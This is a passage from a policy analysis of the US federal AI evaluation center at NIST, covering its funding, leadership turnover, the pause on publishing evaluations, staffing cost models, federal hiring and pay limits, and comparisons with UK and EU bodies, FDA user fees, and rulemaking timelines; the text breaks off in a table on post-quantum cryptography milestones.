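Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal year 2026. That included $55 million for AI, of which $10 million, about half of one percent of NIST's budget, was for the center. The figures come from *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which ARI and 25 other organizations, including Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Workday, asked House appropriators for more.

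The center also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal pool of money for computer projects. IFP says the loan came before the AI Action Plan and had a narrower purpose, which was to create evaluation tools, test models and safeguards, and help federal agencies adopt AI safely. The center spread the loan over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, bringing its 2026 funding to about $15 million.

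| Amount | Purpose | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | Enacted; year ended September 30 |
| $10 million | Technology Modernization Fund loan | About $5 million a year in fiscal 2025 and 2026 |
| $27 million | President's request for fiscal 2027 | Press still reporting $10 million a year in November |
| $20 million | AI Security and Innovation Act | Went through a House committee session in June |
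| $100 million | Great American AI Act, discussion draft | Sponsors pursuing parts of it as separate bills |

The loan explains why published comparisons with Britain differ. Transformer counts it and finds that UK AISI has almost six times the center's funding. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), leaves it out and puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Both ratios imply that Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million a year.

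The loan period ended with fiscal 2026. Unless some money was left over or Congress approved an increase, the center began fiscal 2027 in October with a third less money than it had before.

The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 would have nearly tripled the center's appropriation. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the requested increase was $16.053 million. About $11 million would pay for evaluating the performance, vulnerabilities and national security threats of American and foreign systems. Another $5 million would pay for research and "publishing of evaluations of frontier models," to promote AI that protects free speech and American values. The administration sent Congress the request in April, and two months later the White House reportedly told the center to stop publishing.

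The request also included 34 new positions for AI work. If all of them went to the center, its staff could roughly double. Using IFP's figure for the cost per employee, the new positions would cost about $12 million of the increase, leaving $4 million for computers and contracts.

The same budget would cut NIST as a whole from $1,847.1 million to $853.9 million. About two-thirds of the reduction is one-time projects that Congress had added for 2026, so the total overstates the cut to NIST's regular work. But the administration also wanted to cut NIST's work on biotechnology by $19 million and on quantum technology by $28 million. A small Chem/Bio team inside NIST can consult the agency's biologists, but it would get less help if there were fewer of them.

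Congress moved more slowly than the White House. In late June the House Science Committee took up the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the center into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Some members wanted to go further, Transformer reports, but a procedural rule keeps bills from exceeding the House Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which was $20 million, or $7 million less than the president had requested. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected the bill to let the center do what it already does, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more."

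Few of the people involved defend the center's current funding. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told lawmakers that the center would benefit from more resources, and Representative Obernolte thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. IFP estimates that the full list of assignments would require $84 million. OpenAI also asked policymakers to give the center more money. But on November 8, more than a month into fiscal 2027, the Associated Press put its funding at $10 million a year, which suggests that this support had not led to an appropriation.

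### Losses in 2025 and changes of director

In February 2025, all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs within days, and Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described the AI Safety Institute as gutted. Probationary employees are usually in their first year or two in a federal post and are easier to dismiss than other staff. The institute was little more than a year old, so many of its staff were probably on probation. The Longterm Wiki's entry on the institute gives an unofficial figure of 73 layoffs across NIST, but not how many of those people tested AI models.

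The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the same month. Other parts of NIST also lacked permanent leaders. In June 2025 it had acting heads for finance, legal affairs, facilities, safety, the communications laboratory and the office that coordinates standards (NIST, 2025).

The center went on to test models and publish its findings on the Chinese company DeepSeek, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) points out, so "gutted" was too strong. But its leadership was unstable. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026, and the White House removed him after four days. Transformer says observers attribute this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. If they are right, the government turned away one of the few people with recent experience inside a frontier laboratory partly because he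 gained it at Anthropic.

Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, succeeded him and stayed for three months. The Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation on July 20, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as the center's acting director. A developer that began talks with the center in early April could have dealt with three leaders by the end of July.

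Raman is a mechanical engineer from Purdue University whom the Senate confirmed as head of NIST on May 18. The center reports directly to the director of NIST, so in running the center he now reports to himself. This gives the center direct access to the top of the agency but only part of his attention, because he also has to run NIST, whose budget the president wants to cut by more than half. When Fall resigned in July, press reports suggested that the nomination of a permanent director was still several weeks away. The Associated Press found the post still vacant in November.

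### The halt to publishing evaluations

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order on frontier models, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the Journal relied on unnamed sources. The Commerce Department had already removed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website in May.

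Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter on June 26. He argued that published findings help other researchers and strengthen the field of AI evaluation. He also cited the commercial and strategic value of the center's reports, which had publicly compared Chinese models with American ones and described security flaws in DeepSeek's models so that businesses could avoid them. Budd supported the National Security Agency's role under the new order, but he wanted the center to continue its work alongside the other agencies and to publish its findings "to the extent possible."

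Budd addressed the letter to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who both work for the president. Commerce Secretary Lutnick, whose department includes the center, only received a copy. Senator Budd wanted the center to publish again, and he evidently thought the decision lay with the White House.

The center did not stop publishing completely. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on July 17, about five weeks after the reported halt and nine days after the center finished the work. The center's joint assessment with Britain of Kimi K3 followed on July 23. Later the center released an assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, and the draft on uplift, which is open for comment until February 22, 2027. The Associated Press's report that the center "has stopped publishing its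 research" is therefore overstated.

All three assessments cover Chinese models. American models appear mainly for comparison, as when the center judges GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Perhaps officials lifted the halt for Chinese models, or never meant it to cover them. The halt may also have changed less than the headlines implied, because the center's earlier reports under the CAISI name were largely about DeepSeek. The joint pre-deployment test with Britain dates from the time of the AI Safety Institute, according to NIST's list of the center's publications.

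Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, made a narrower complaint on August 13. Under the AI Action Plan, the center was to publish its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models "as appropriate." Khanna cited reports that the center's latest evaluations no longer included these findings. He asked Lutnick to explain by September 1 why the White House had blocked the center's reports, and whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda.

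For American models, the public mostly depends on what developers disclose about the center's tests. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by the American center. The center may have kept its findings confidential or found nothing. Outsiders cannot tell which, so they cannot judge how good its tests of American models are.

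### Who directs the center

Formally, the center reports to Raman, who reports to Lutnick. But a senior Commerce official told The Information that around April 2026 Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the center with him. Reuters relayed this on October 12, along with news that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The center has only thirty or forty people, so these three could be most of its leadership.

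The Associated Press published a less specific account on November 8, based on two former government officials who said people at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. They said the conversations were continuing, and the AP did not identify the office or confirm that anyone had moved. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

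The two accounts are compatible, and they suggest an arrangement that no public document describes. If Raman approved a report and Cairncross wanted to withhold it, outsiders could not look up whose decision was final.

The White House was also divided. In June, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI policy, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Cairncross's head of policy, Thomas Lind, was about to leave, which would further reduce the administration's technical expertise. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal AI policy. Staff who move to the White House may therefore find several people there expecting to direct them.

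### Influence and independence

A White House official told The Information that the move was prompted by problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, which had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions are made. Others told the Associated Press that the move might give the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

Events earlier in the year support this argument. The Commerce Department formally made the decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The center appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall received a briefing on its technical abilities, but the evaluations seem to have had little effect on what happened.

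The British institute shows that a testing body can be close to the head of government and still do well. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. It has no regulatory powers either, but other parts of the British government use its work. Unlike the federal center's findings, its findings also appear in developers' own public reports.

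Critics of the American arrangement worry that the White House will politicize judgments about issues such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, and could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who would make policy in the public interest. The reported halt in June and the removal of Burns give these worries some basis. But both happened while the center belonged entirely to the Commerce Department, so keeping it there would not protect it from the same treatment.

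Moving the center from NIST to Cairncross's office makes it easier for a warning to reach the president's advisers, but also easier for them to withhold it. Suppose the center finds, two weeks before Alder releases Heron, that the model can break into power companies' networks. From NIST, the finding would have to pass through Raman and Lutnick before it reached the officials talking to Alder. Someone on Cairncross's staff could raise it the same afternoon. But the White House has also promised American dominance in AI, and an official there could decide not to pass the finding on.

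Some members of Congress want to settle by law where the center belongs. The AI Security and Innovation Act would call for a study of whether to move the center from NIST to another Commerce Department office or make it a separate agency within the department. The Great American AI Act would move it out of NIST. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, partly because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with warning about a profitable product. The Energy Department also has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

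A law of this kind could help the center recruit, because people are more willing to join an office that will still exist in two years. It would protect the center's findings only if it also required the center to publish them, except for details that would help an attacker. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars and publishes the results, so car buyers can see a bad result even if officials would rather withhold it.

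## What a full staff would cost and how it could be hired

The Institute for Progress thinks CAISI needs $84 million a year, which would pay for about 184 people. The center's budget today is about $10 million. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, puts the center's current staff at 20 to 30 full-time employees, which is at or below the low end of what its budget suggests. Congress could provide the money with one line in an appropriations law. Hiring another 150 people would take much longer, because federal pay normally stops at about half of what a typical software engineer earns at an AI company.

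### The cost model

In May 2026, the Institute for Progress estimated the annual cost of two versions of the center. It reviewed the assignments the AI Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary had given the center, consulted people at leading evaluation organizations, and compared its staffing figures with those of Britain's AI Security Institute. A limited center, at $26 million, would write baseline standards and test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks. An equipped center, at $84 million, would carry out every assignment and test models more often and more thoroughly.

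Both prices follow from one formula:

cost = *N* × $195,200 × 1.8 × 1.10 × 1.18

*N* is the number of employees, and the next two numbers are the salary and multiplier the think tank used to estimate $350,000 per employee. The multiplier comes from NIST's budget, where the ratio was 1.78 in fiscal 2025. The factor of 1.10 adds other overhead. The last factor adds 10 percent for contracts and grants and 8 percent for computing.

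One employee therefore costs about $351,000 with benefits, $386,000 with the extra overhead, and $456,000 with a share of the contracts and computers. Dividing the two budgets by $456,000 gives 57 employees for the limited center and 184 for the equipped one. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a later report from the same think tank, also gives a staff of 184, so the formula seems to reproduce the model correctly.

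| | Limited center | Equipped center |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 57 | 184 |
| Salaries, benefits and internal costs | $20.0 million | $64.7 million |
| Other overhead | $2.0 million | $6.5 million |
| Contracts and grants | $2.2 million | $7.1 million |
| Computing | $1.8 million | $5.7 million |
| Total | $26 million | $84 million |

Apart from the two totals and the staff of 184, the numbers in this table are arithmetic from the think tank's percentages.

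The same arithmetic shows how many of the 184 people would work on each of the model's four groups of assignments. The model gives a separate cost for each group, and dividing that cost by $351,000 gives almost exactly a whole number.

| Work | Cost | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
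| Monitoring the field and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, contact with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Leadership, operations, briefing and other support | $12.6 million | 36 |

The last row, for support staff, is the total minus the 148 people in the other rows. That is one support employee for every four other employees, although the think tank says it used ratios of one for every six to ten technical employees. It may have applied the ratio to each kind of support separately. With a single ratio of one to six for all support, the center would need about 25 support staff and would save around $5 million.

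### Weak points in the estimate

In the model, everyone earns the same salary. The Institute for Progress acknowledges that this overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers, who would need to be paid more than the ordinary scale allows. If all 184 employees earned $250,600, the normal ceiling on federal pay in 2025, the total under the same formula would be about $108 million.

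The staffing model's assumption about how long tests last is less certain. The model has 70 people developing evaluations and standards and only 39 running evaluations and monitoring the field. The think tank expects a set of tests to run for many years before it needs major updates, so the center could move its engineers to other work once the tests are built. That is optimistic for frontier AI models. Once every new model passes a test, the results no longer separate dangerous models from safe ones, and some models have already found the answers to benchmarks on the internet. If a test is useful for only two years, most of the 70 will have to start on its replacement almost as soon as they finish it.

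The model also assigns few people to general tests of capability, on the grounds that industry already does these well. This makes sense for a center that advises policymakers but would be riskier for a regulator, which would depend on Alder to report whether Heron was capable enough to need a stricter review.

The computing budget of $5.7 million is modest. If renting one advanced AI chip costs $3 an hour, it would pay for about 216 chips running all year. The America First Policy Institute points out that commercial data centers have tens or hundreds of thousands. The center can manage with far fewer because it does not train frontier models, and developers usually run their closed models on their own machines. But it would need its own secure computers to combine a model with classified information about weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI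 Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged center with dedicated high-security computing, which would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Setting it up would cost another $155 million to $275 million, or two to three years of the equipped center's whole budget.

The model's biggest limitation is that it estimates the cost of the AI Action Plan, which contains no licensing or enforcement. The estimate includes nothing for judging applications, taking a company to court or stationing evaluators inside developers, as the SAFE AI Act would require. It does include hackathons and the promotion of American standards abroad, which a regulator would not need.

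Suppose the center put ten evaluators in each of five frontier companies and hired 30 lawyers and investigators. At $456,000 each, these 80 people would add about $36 million, for a total of $120 million. These staff numbers are invented, and doubling them to 160 people would bring the total to nearly $160 million. Even that would be small beside the federal budget, and finding the people would be harder than paying for them.

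Fist and colleagues call $84 million a minimum. They think the government would need substantially more to manage rapid automation of AI research, and want CAISSI to station staff inside companies. But they consider the center's autonomy more important than its size. In their view, it needs a direct line to a senior official in the White House or the cabinet, and authority to offer its expertise across the government.

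### Obernolte's $100 million and other sources of money

Political estimates are in the same range. When the House Science Committee took up Representative Obernolte's bill in June, he offered an amendment to raise the center's funding to $100 million a year. He withdrew it because he could not yet know exactly what the center would need, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. The committee then unanimously approved the bill with the original $20 million.

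The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, recommends between $50 million and $100 million, which would pay for 110 to 219 people at $456,000 per employee. A more technocratic think tank and a Republican committee member arrived at similar amounts. But the two think tanks started from largely the same list of assignments, so their agreement is weak evidence about what a licensing agency would cost.

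The president's request of $27 million for fiscal 2027 would pay for the limited center. The Institute for Progress notes that the administration prepared the request before the release of Mythos and GPT-5.5, and suggests several other sources of money. One is NIST's laboratory account of about $1.1 billion, of which managers can redirect roughly 70 percent. An equipped center would take about 11 percent of that flexible money. Other laboratories would lose that amount on top of the president's proposed cuts.

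The Commerce Department also has a fund for nonrecurring expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year, and other agencies could buy evaluations from CAISI. These sources suit equipment and single projects better than salaries, because people who leave a company for a government post will want to know that their salary is funded beyond the first year.

### Hiring routes

Federal agencies ordinarily rank applicants under detailed rules that Congress and earlier administrations designed to prevent favoritism. Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip much of this process when it has a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment, has approved this authority for technical AI posts through 2028, according to the America First Policy Institute.

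CAISSI has used it. In a vacancy notice for its Frontier Assessment team, issued under its previous name, CAISI, the center said it would not rate or rank applicants or give preference to military veterans. Anyone who meets the minimum requirements goes straight to the hiring manager.

Direct hire does not remove the other requirements in the same notice. Applicants need a year of specialized experience and must demonstrate attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving. New employees must file a financial disclosure report within 30 days and may have to serve a trial year. At the end of that year they lose their jobs unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them advances the public interest. The appointment can last up to four years without a new competition. An engineer with an offer from an AI company may not want to take a large pay cut for a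 job that ends by default after a year, particularly after the dismissals of 2025.

Several other routes could bring in people whom direct hire misses:

- **Senior technical grades.** NIST can appoint a limited number of senior scientists and specialists above the ordinary scale. These grades suit team leaders, but the government has too few of them to staff a whole center.
- **Excepted service.** OPM can exempt certain posts from competitive hiring, so that an agency can recruit a particular person it already has in mind.
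- **Temporary assignments.** Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers can lend staff to an agency and share the cost. AI companies cannot take part. The Pentagon has a separate exchange program for private companies, which Congress would have to extend to civilian agencies.
- **Details.** Another agency can send an employee to CAISSI for a time. If the arrangement is non-reimbursable, the home agency keeps paying the salary, so it has good reason to ask for the person back.

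The Institute for Progress regards temporary assignments and details as stopgaps that would not be enough to staff even a limited center. They may still be the best way to get a specialist for a few months. For example, a virologist from the Energy Department could help write a test for biological risks without taking a permanent post at NIST.

The US Tech Force, which OPM announced in December 2025, is larger. It plans to place 1,000 fellows in technical jobs across the government for one or two years, and it received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Most large agencies would get teams of 30 to 40, and one such team would more than double CAISI's staff. But agencies have to pay the fellows' salaries themselves. The America First Policy Institute suggests that Congress cover a third.

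It also proposes a reserve of technologists who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private-sector jobs. The proposal is meant for the Pentagon, where a part-time engineer from an AI company might help install software. At CAISSI, the same engineer could end up testing a model made by their employer or a competitor.

NIST can also work with people who are not federal employees. Under its Professional Research Experience Program, partner institutions employ researchers who work alongside NIST staff. *NIST PREP AI Computer Scientist*, a vacancy notice from the university consortium SURA, lists a salary of $80,000 to $150,000. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new federally funded research center under the Commerce Department. A contractor would run the center and could set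 salaries outside the federal scale. The department would still need its own experts to judge the contractor's work.

### Pay and turnover

In April 2026, NIST's job posting *Applied AI Technical Lead & Strategic Analyst (Information Technology Laboratory)* (2026) listed a salary of $121,785 to $187,093. The job was in another part of NIST, but a technical lead at CAISI would probably earn a similar salary.

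Agencies may pay bonuses of up to 25 percent of salary, or 50 percent with OPM's approval, according to the America First Policy Institute. An employee with a salary of $195,200 could receive $244,000 in total with a 25 percent bonus. A 50 percent bonus would bring the total to $292,800, but the pay ceiling would limit it to $250,600. OPM can approve "critical position pay" above the ceiling for particular jobs.

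The brief compares these limits with a median of more than $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies, using undated figures from the website Levels.fyi. It also mentions reports that in 2025 Meta offered a recruit as much as $1.5 billion. The median is the more useful comparison because the center mostly needs good engineers, not the few people who receive such offers. Pay at AI companies also includes shares, whose value can change a great deal before employees can sell them.

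Federal conflict-of-interest rules can also require new employees to sell their shares in companies that their work affects. An engineer who leaves OpenAI for CAISI may therefore give up future gains on the company's stock as well as a large salary. Congress could raise the pay limits, but it would be hard to relax the conflict-of-interest rules for people who test their former employer's models.

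Some people will accept lower pay for a year or two. Kratsios told the House committee that the government should recruit talented people for "tours of duty," FedScoop reports. This is realistic and would bring in recent knowledge of how developers work, but it also means constant recruitment. To maintain a staff of 184, a center would need to hire 46 people a year if they stayed for four years on average, and 92 if they stayed for two. Even 46 is more than CAISI's entire staff.

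Frequent departures would also make reviews less consistent. Heron's reviewers had to decide how to count server crashes, and the next team should know what they decided and why. A center that relies on two-year tours needs some permanent staff to write down such decisions and apply them to the next developer.

### Britain and the European Union

The British AI Security Institute is the closest example of what an equipped CAISSI might look like. Its parent ministry, the science and technology department DSIT (2025), allocated it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that through 2029/30. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread over the three years from 2027/28, that would raise the institute's budget to £100 million a year.

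*UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, converts the new £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, the original £60 million a year is about $80 million, nearly what the equipped American center would cost. DSIT reports that the institute has tested over 30 advanced models.

The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI evaluation if it devoted the same share of its government budget to the work as Britain does. The comparison shows how low a priority the work has in Washington, but it is a poor guide to the cost, because testing Heron takes about as many engineers in a large country as in a small one.

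Most offers for technical roles at Britain's AI Security Institute are between £65,000 and £145,000, or roughly $87,000 to $195,000, according to its recruitment notice, *Expression of Interest*. The upper figure is almost exactly the top of the ordinary American federal pay scale in 2025. The institute reaches it by adding a technical allowance of £70,395 to a civil service base salary of £74,605. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97 percent applies only to the base.

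Britain hired more than 100 technical staff without paying more than the American government could, probably in part because competing offers are lower in London than in San Francisco. The notice also advertises benefits that CAISSI cannot easily offer, such as direct lines to the prime minister's office, ample computing power, early access to several frontier models and opportunities to publish. According to the notice, the British institute may be able to hire people of any nationality, whereas CAISSI requires US citizenship. Most employees of American AI developers are foreign nationals, according to the America First Policy Institute. If that is right, the citizenship rule excludes more than half of the most obvious candidates regardless of pay.

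Britain's institute has no power over developers, so its budget does not include enforcement either. The European Union's AI Office, which began work in 2024 as part of the European Commission, does have such powers and applies the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the act has allowed the Commission to demand documents, evaluate models and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

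The European Commission planned a staff of about 140 for its AI Office and had hired more than 125 by 2025. The office's initial budget of €46.5 million came from existing programs. Only part of this staff and budget goes to supervising frontier models, because the office also promotes AI in industry and coordinates policy among member states. The Commission has also offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

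Many of the office's specialists are contract staff, with starting salaries of roughly €50,000 to €75,000 a year before allowances. They pay a special EU tax instead of national income tax. Even so, most would earn more in London, and far more at an AI developer. Companies have to answer the office's questions, which gives its staff a type of influence that Britain's institute cannot offer, but the two recruit from much the same small group of people.

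| | Staff | Annual budget | Pay for technical staff | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | 20 to 30 full-time | About $10 million | Up to $195,200 in ordinary salary (2025) | None |
| Equipped CAISSI, as proposed | 184 | $84 million | $195,200 assumed for everyone | None assumed |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical, plus others | £60 million planned, before the October increase | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 | None |
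| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025, for all its tasks | €46.5 million at the start | Roughly €50,000 to €75,000 to start, plus allowances | Document requests, evaluations, fines |

### User fees at the Food and Drug Administration

A regulator can also charge the companies it reviews. The best-known American example is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the late 1980s, a new drug typically waited more than two years for approval, partly because the agency had too few reviewers. Manufacturers lost a month of sales under patent for each month they waited, so they were willing to pay for faster decisions.

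The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 introduced a fee for each application and annual fees for factories and for products already on the market. The application fee began at $100,000. The law set total revenue at $36 million for fiscal 1993, rising to $84 million by 1997. The 1997 figure matches the cost of an equipped CAISSI, though a dollar bought about twice as much then. The FDA used the money to hire around 600 additional reviewers and support staff.

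In return, the FDA agreed that by 1997 it would act on 90 percent of standard applications within 12 months, and on urgent ones within six. Acting meant giving an answer, which could be a refusal or a request for more data. The FDA would lose the right to collect the fees if congressional appropriations fell below a set level, so legislators could not simply replace public money with industry's.

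The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. In *Approval Times For New Drugs* (2003), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that the number of staff mattered and that the source of the money made little difference. If they are right, Congress could have had the same improvement by paying for the reviewers itself, which it had not done in the years before the fees.

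Critics object that the fees, which now pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs, make the agency dependent on the companies it regulates. The law that authorizes the fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with industry. If Congress let the law lapse, many reviewers could lose their jobs. The agency may therefore hesitate to anger the companies, even though no application fee depends on the result of the review.

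The evidence on safety is mixed. The GAO found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons was about 3.1 percent in the eight years before the fees and 3.5 percent in the eight years after. The numbers of drugs were small, so the difference could easily be chance. But in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the result, using the agency's own records. The study is more about the deadlines than the fees, but companies agreed to the fees because they came with deadlines.

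The same objection applies more strongly to fees on frontier models, because so few companies would pay them. If five developers split the cost of an $84 million center equally, each would pay $16.8 million. All five could afford that, but losing one would remove a fifth of the budget. Income from a charge per model would be even less predictable. If the charge were set for 20 models a year, it would be $4.2 million per model, close to the FDA's current fee for a full drug application. In a year with only ten models, the center would lose half its income but still have all its staff to pay. Annual fees that do not depend on the number of releases would avoid this.

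CAISI could not introduce such fees under its current voluntary agreements, because a developer could avoid the charge by declining the test. Congress would have to make both the review and the payment compulsory. The Institute for Progress supports the EPIC Act, which would create a nonprofit foundation through which companies and philanthropies could donate to support NIST. Donations would be useful for fellowships and research, but they would be worse than fees for funding reviews, because a company could stop donating after a bad result but would still owe a fee required by law.

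The fees did not exempt the FDA from federal pay limits, and more than twenty years later it still had trouble filling scientific posts it had the money for. Congress addressed this in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which let the agency appoint scientific and technical experts outside the ordinary hiring rules and pay them up to the president's salary of $400,000. A similar clause for CAISSI would close more than half the gap between the federal pay ceiling and median pay at AI companies.

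## How a testing standard is written and kept up to date

Even a fully staffed testing center would need a written standard before it could fail a model. A federal agency can get one in two ways. NIST can publish guidelines or help private standards bodies write theirs. These standards are voluntary and take from several months to about three years to produce. A regulator can instead issue a binding rule, which usually takes two to four years. By comparison, the best score on one well-known AI test rose from 8 to 74 percent in less than two years.

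### Guidelines and consensus standards

A few specialists at NIST draft a guideline from their own testing experience and published research. NIST puts the draft online and asks for comments by email. The draft on benchmark evaluations was open for 60 days and the draft on uplift for 90. The specialists then revise the text and publish either a final version or another draft. The AI Safety Institute published a draft on preventing the misuse of models in July 2024 and a second draft in January 2025, with comments open until March 15, according to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024).

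The process takes little work because NIST has no legal duty to answer each comment. NIST said the center did not plan to publish the comments on its benchmark draft. A researcher who reports a flaw may therefore never learn whether anyone at the center understood it, and other researchers cannot build on the comment.

A consensus standard takes longer, usually about three years at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Members propose a project, a working group drafts the text, and national bodies vote on it, often more than once. NIST sends staff to such committees but does not control what the committees write. American policy lets the private sector lead, so the companies that a standard would cover help draft it. They know the technology best and, unlike most university researchers, can afford to send people to three years of meetings.

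Since March 2025, NIST has been trying to speed up the writing of standards with "zero drafts." It collects public comments, writes a complete first text and offers it to a standards body, so that the body's committee has a text to edit at its first meeting. AI testing is one of the first two topics. A January 2026 report for NIST still listed testing methods among the areas that urgently needed standards.

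### Rulemaking, step by step

A binding standard has to go through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency proposes a rule, takes comments and issues a final rule. Heron's limit was set this way. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) describes the steps and the staff involved. The comment period and final waiting period in this table are typical for a major rule.

| Step | Work | People | Time |
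|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Gather data, choose options, get managers' approval | Technical experts, managers | No fixed length, sometimes a large part of the total |
| Proposed rule | Draft the text and the reasons, estimate costs and paperwork | Economists, lawyers, policy staff, technical experts | Months to years |
| White House review | Negotiate changes with the budget office and other agencies | The same team | Generally up to 90 days |
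| Public comment | Publish the proposal and collect objections | The same team | Often 60 days |
| Final rule | Answer the comments, revise the text and the analyses | The same team | Months to years |
| Second White House review | Negotiate again | The same team | Generally up to 90 days |
| Publication | Wait for the rule to take effect | Staff who explain it to companies | Usually 60 days |

The reviews, comment period and final wait can take up to 300 days in total, not counting drafting.

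The GAO examined 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The advocacy group Public Citizen found an average of 2.4 years for economically significant rules, according to Safety+Health's *Public Citizen*. Rules that began with an advance notice, in which an agency asks for information before it proposes anything, took 4.4 years. But Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) points out that the notice may not cause the delay, since agencies may use it mostly for difficult rules. A first rule on frontier models would be difficult. The SAFE AI Act allows 18 months before most of its measures start, which is shorter than both the GAO and Public Citizen averages.

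Nobody knows how many people a rule like this would need. The GAO asked agencies for staff hours and costs, but they had little systematic data. CAISI's six teams could supply the technical experts, but a regulator would have to find the economists and lawyers elsewhere.

White House review can also change the substance of a rule. White House officials reviewed 12 of the 16 rules the GAO examined, and 10 came back with changes, including four with changes to the regulatory text itself. One change, in a rule on dietary supplements, cut the time manufacturers had to keep samples from three years to two. The proposed regulator in the Commerce Department would face the same review, which could, for example, raise Heron's limit from 25 percent to 35.

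An agency can skip the proposal if it finds "good cause," for example in a public health emergency. It normally asks for comments after issuing the rule instead. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), which covers January 2013 to January 2025, found that agencies cited good cause for about 71 percent of major interim final rules. In each year without a pandemic, they issued only two to ten major rules without a prior proposal. A new type of cyberattack might justify an emergency test, but the ordinary release of a better model probably would not, because it is predictable.

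### Post-quantum cryptography

NIST's post-quantum cryptography program shows how well the agency can write a standard when it has enough help. A large quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic. Nobody has built one yet, but a spy can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once such a computer exists. In December 2016, NIST invited anyone in the world to submit replacement algorithms.

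NIST accepted 69 submissions as complete and published their designs. Cryptographers, many of whom had entries of their own, then spent years trying to break them. NIST's *Fourth Round Status Report* (2025) describes this as a "public, competition-like process." Most of the dates below come from NIST's news archive, and the last two come from its *PQC Standardization Process*.

| Date | Milestone |
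|---|---|
| December 2016 | Open call for algorithms |
| January 2019 | Report on the first round; 26 candidates stay in |
| July 2020 | Seven finalists and eight alternates |
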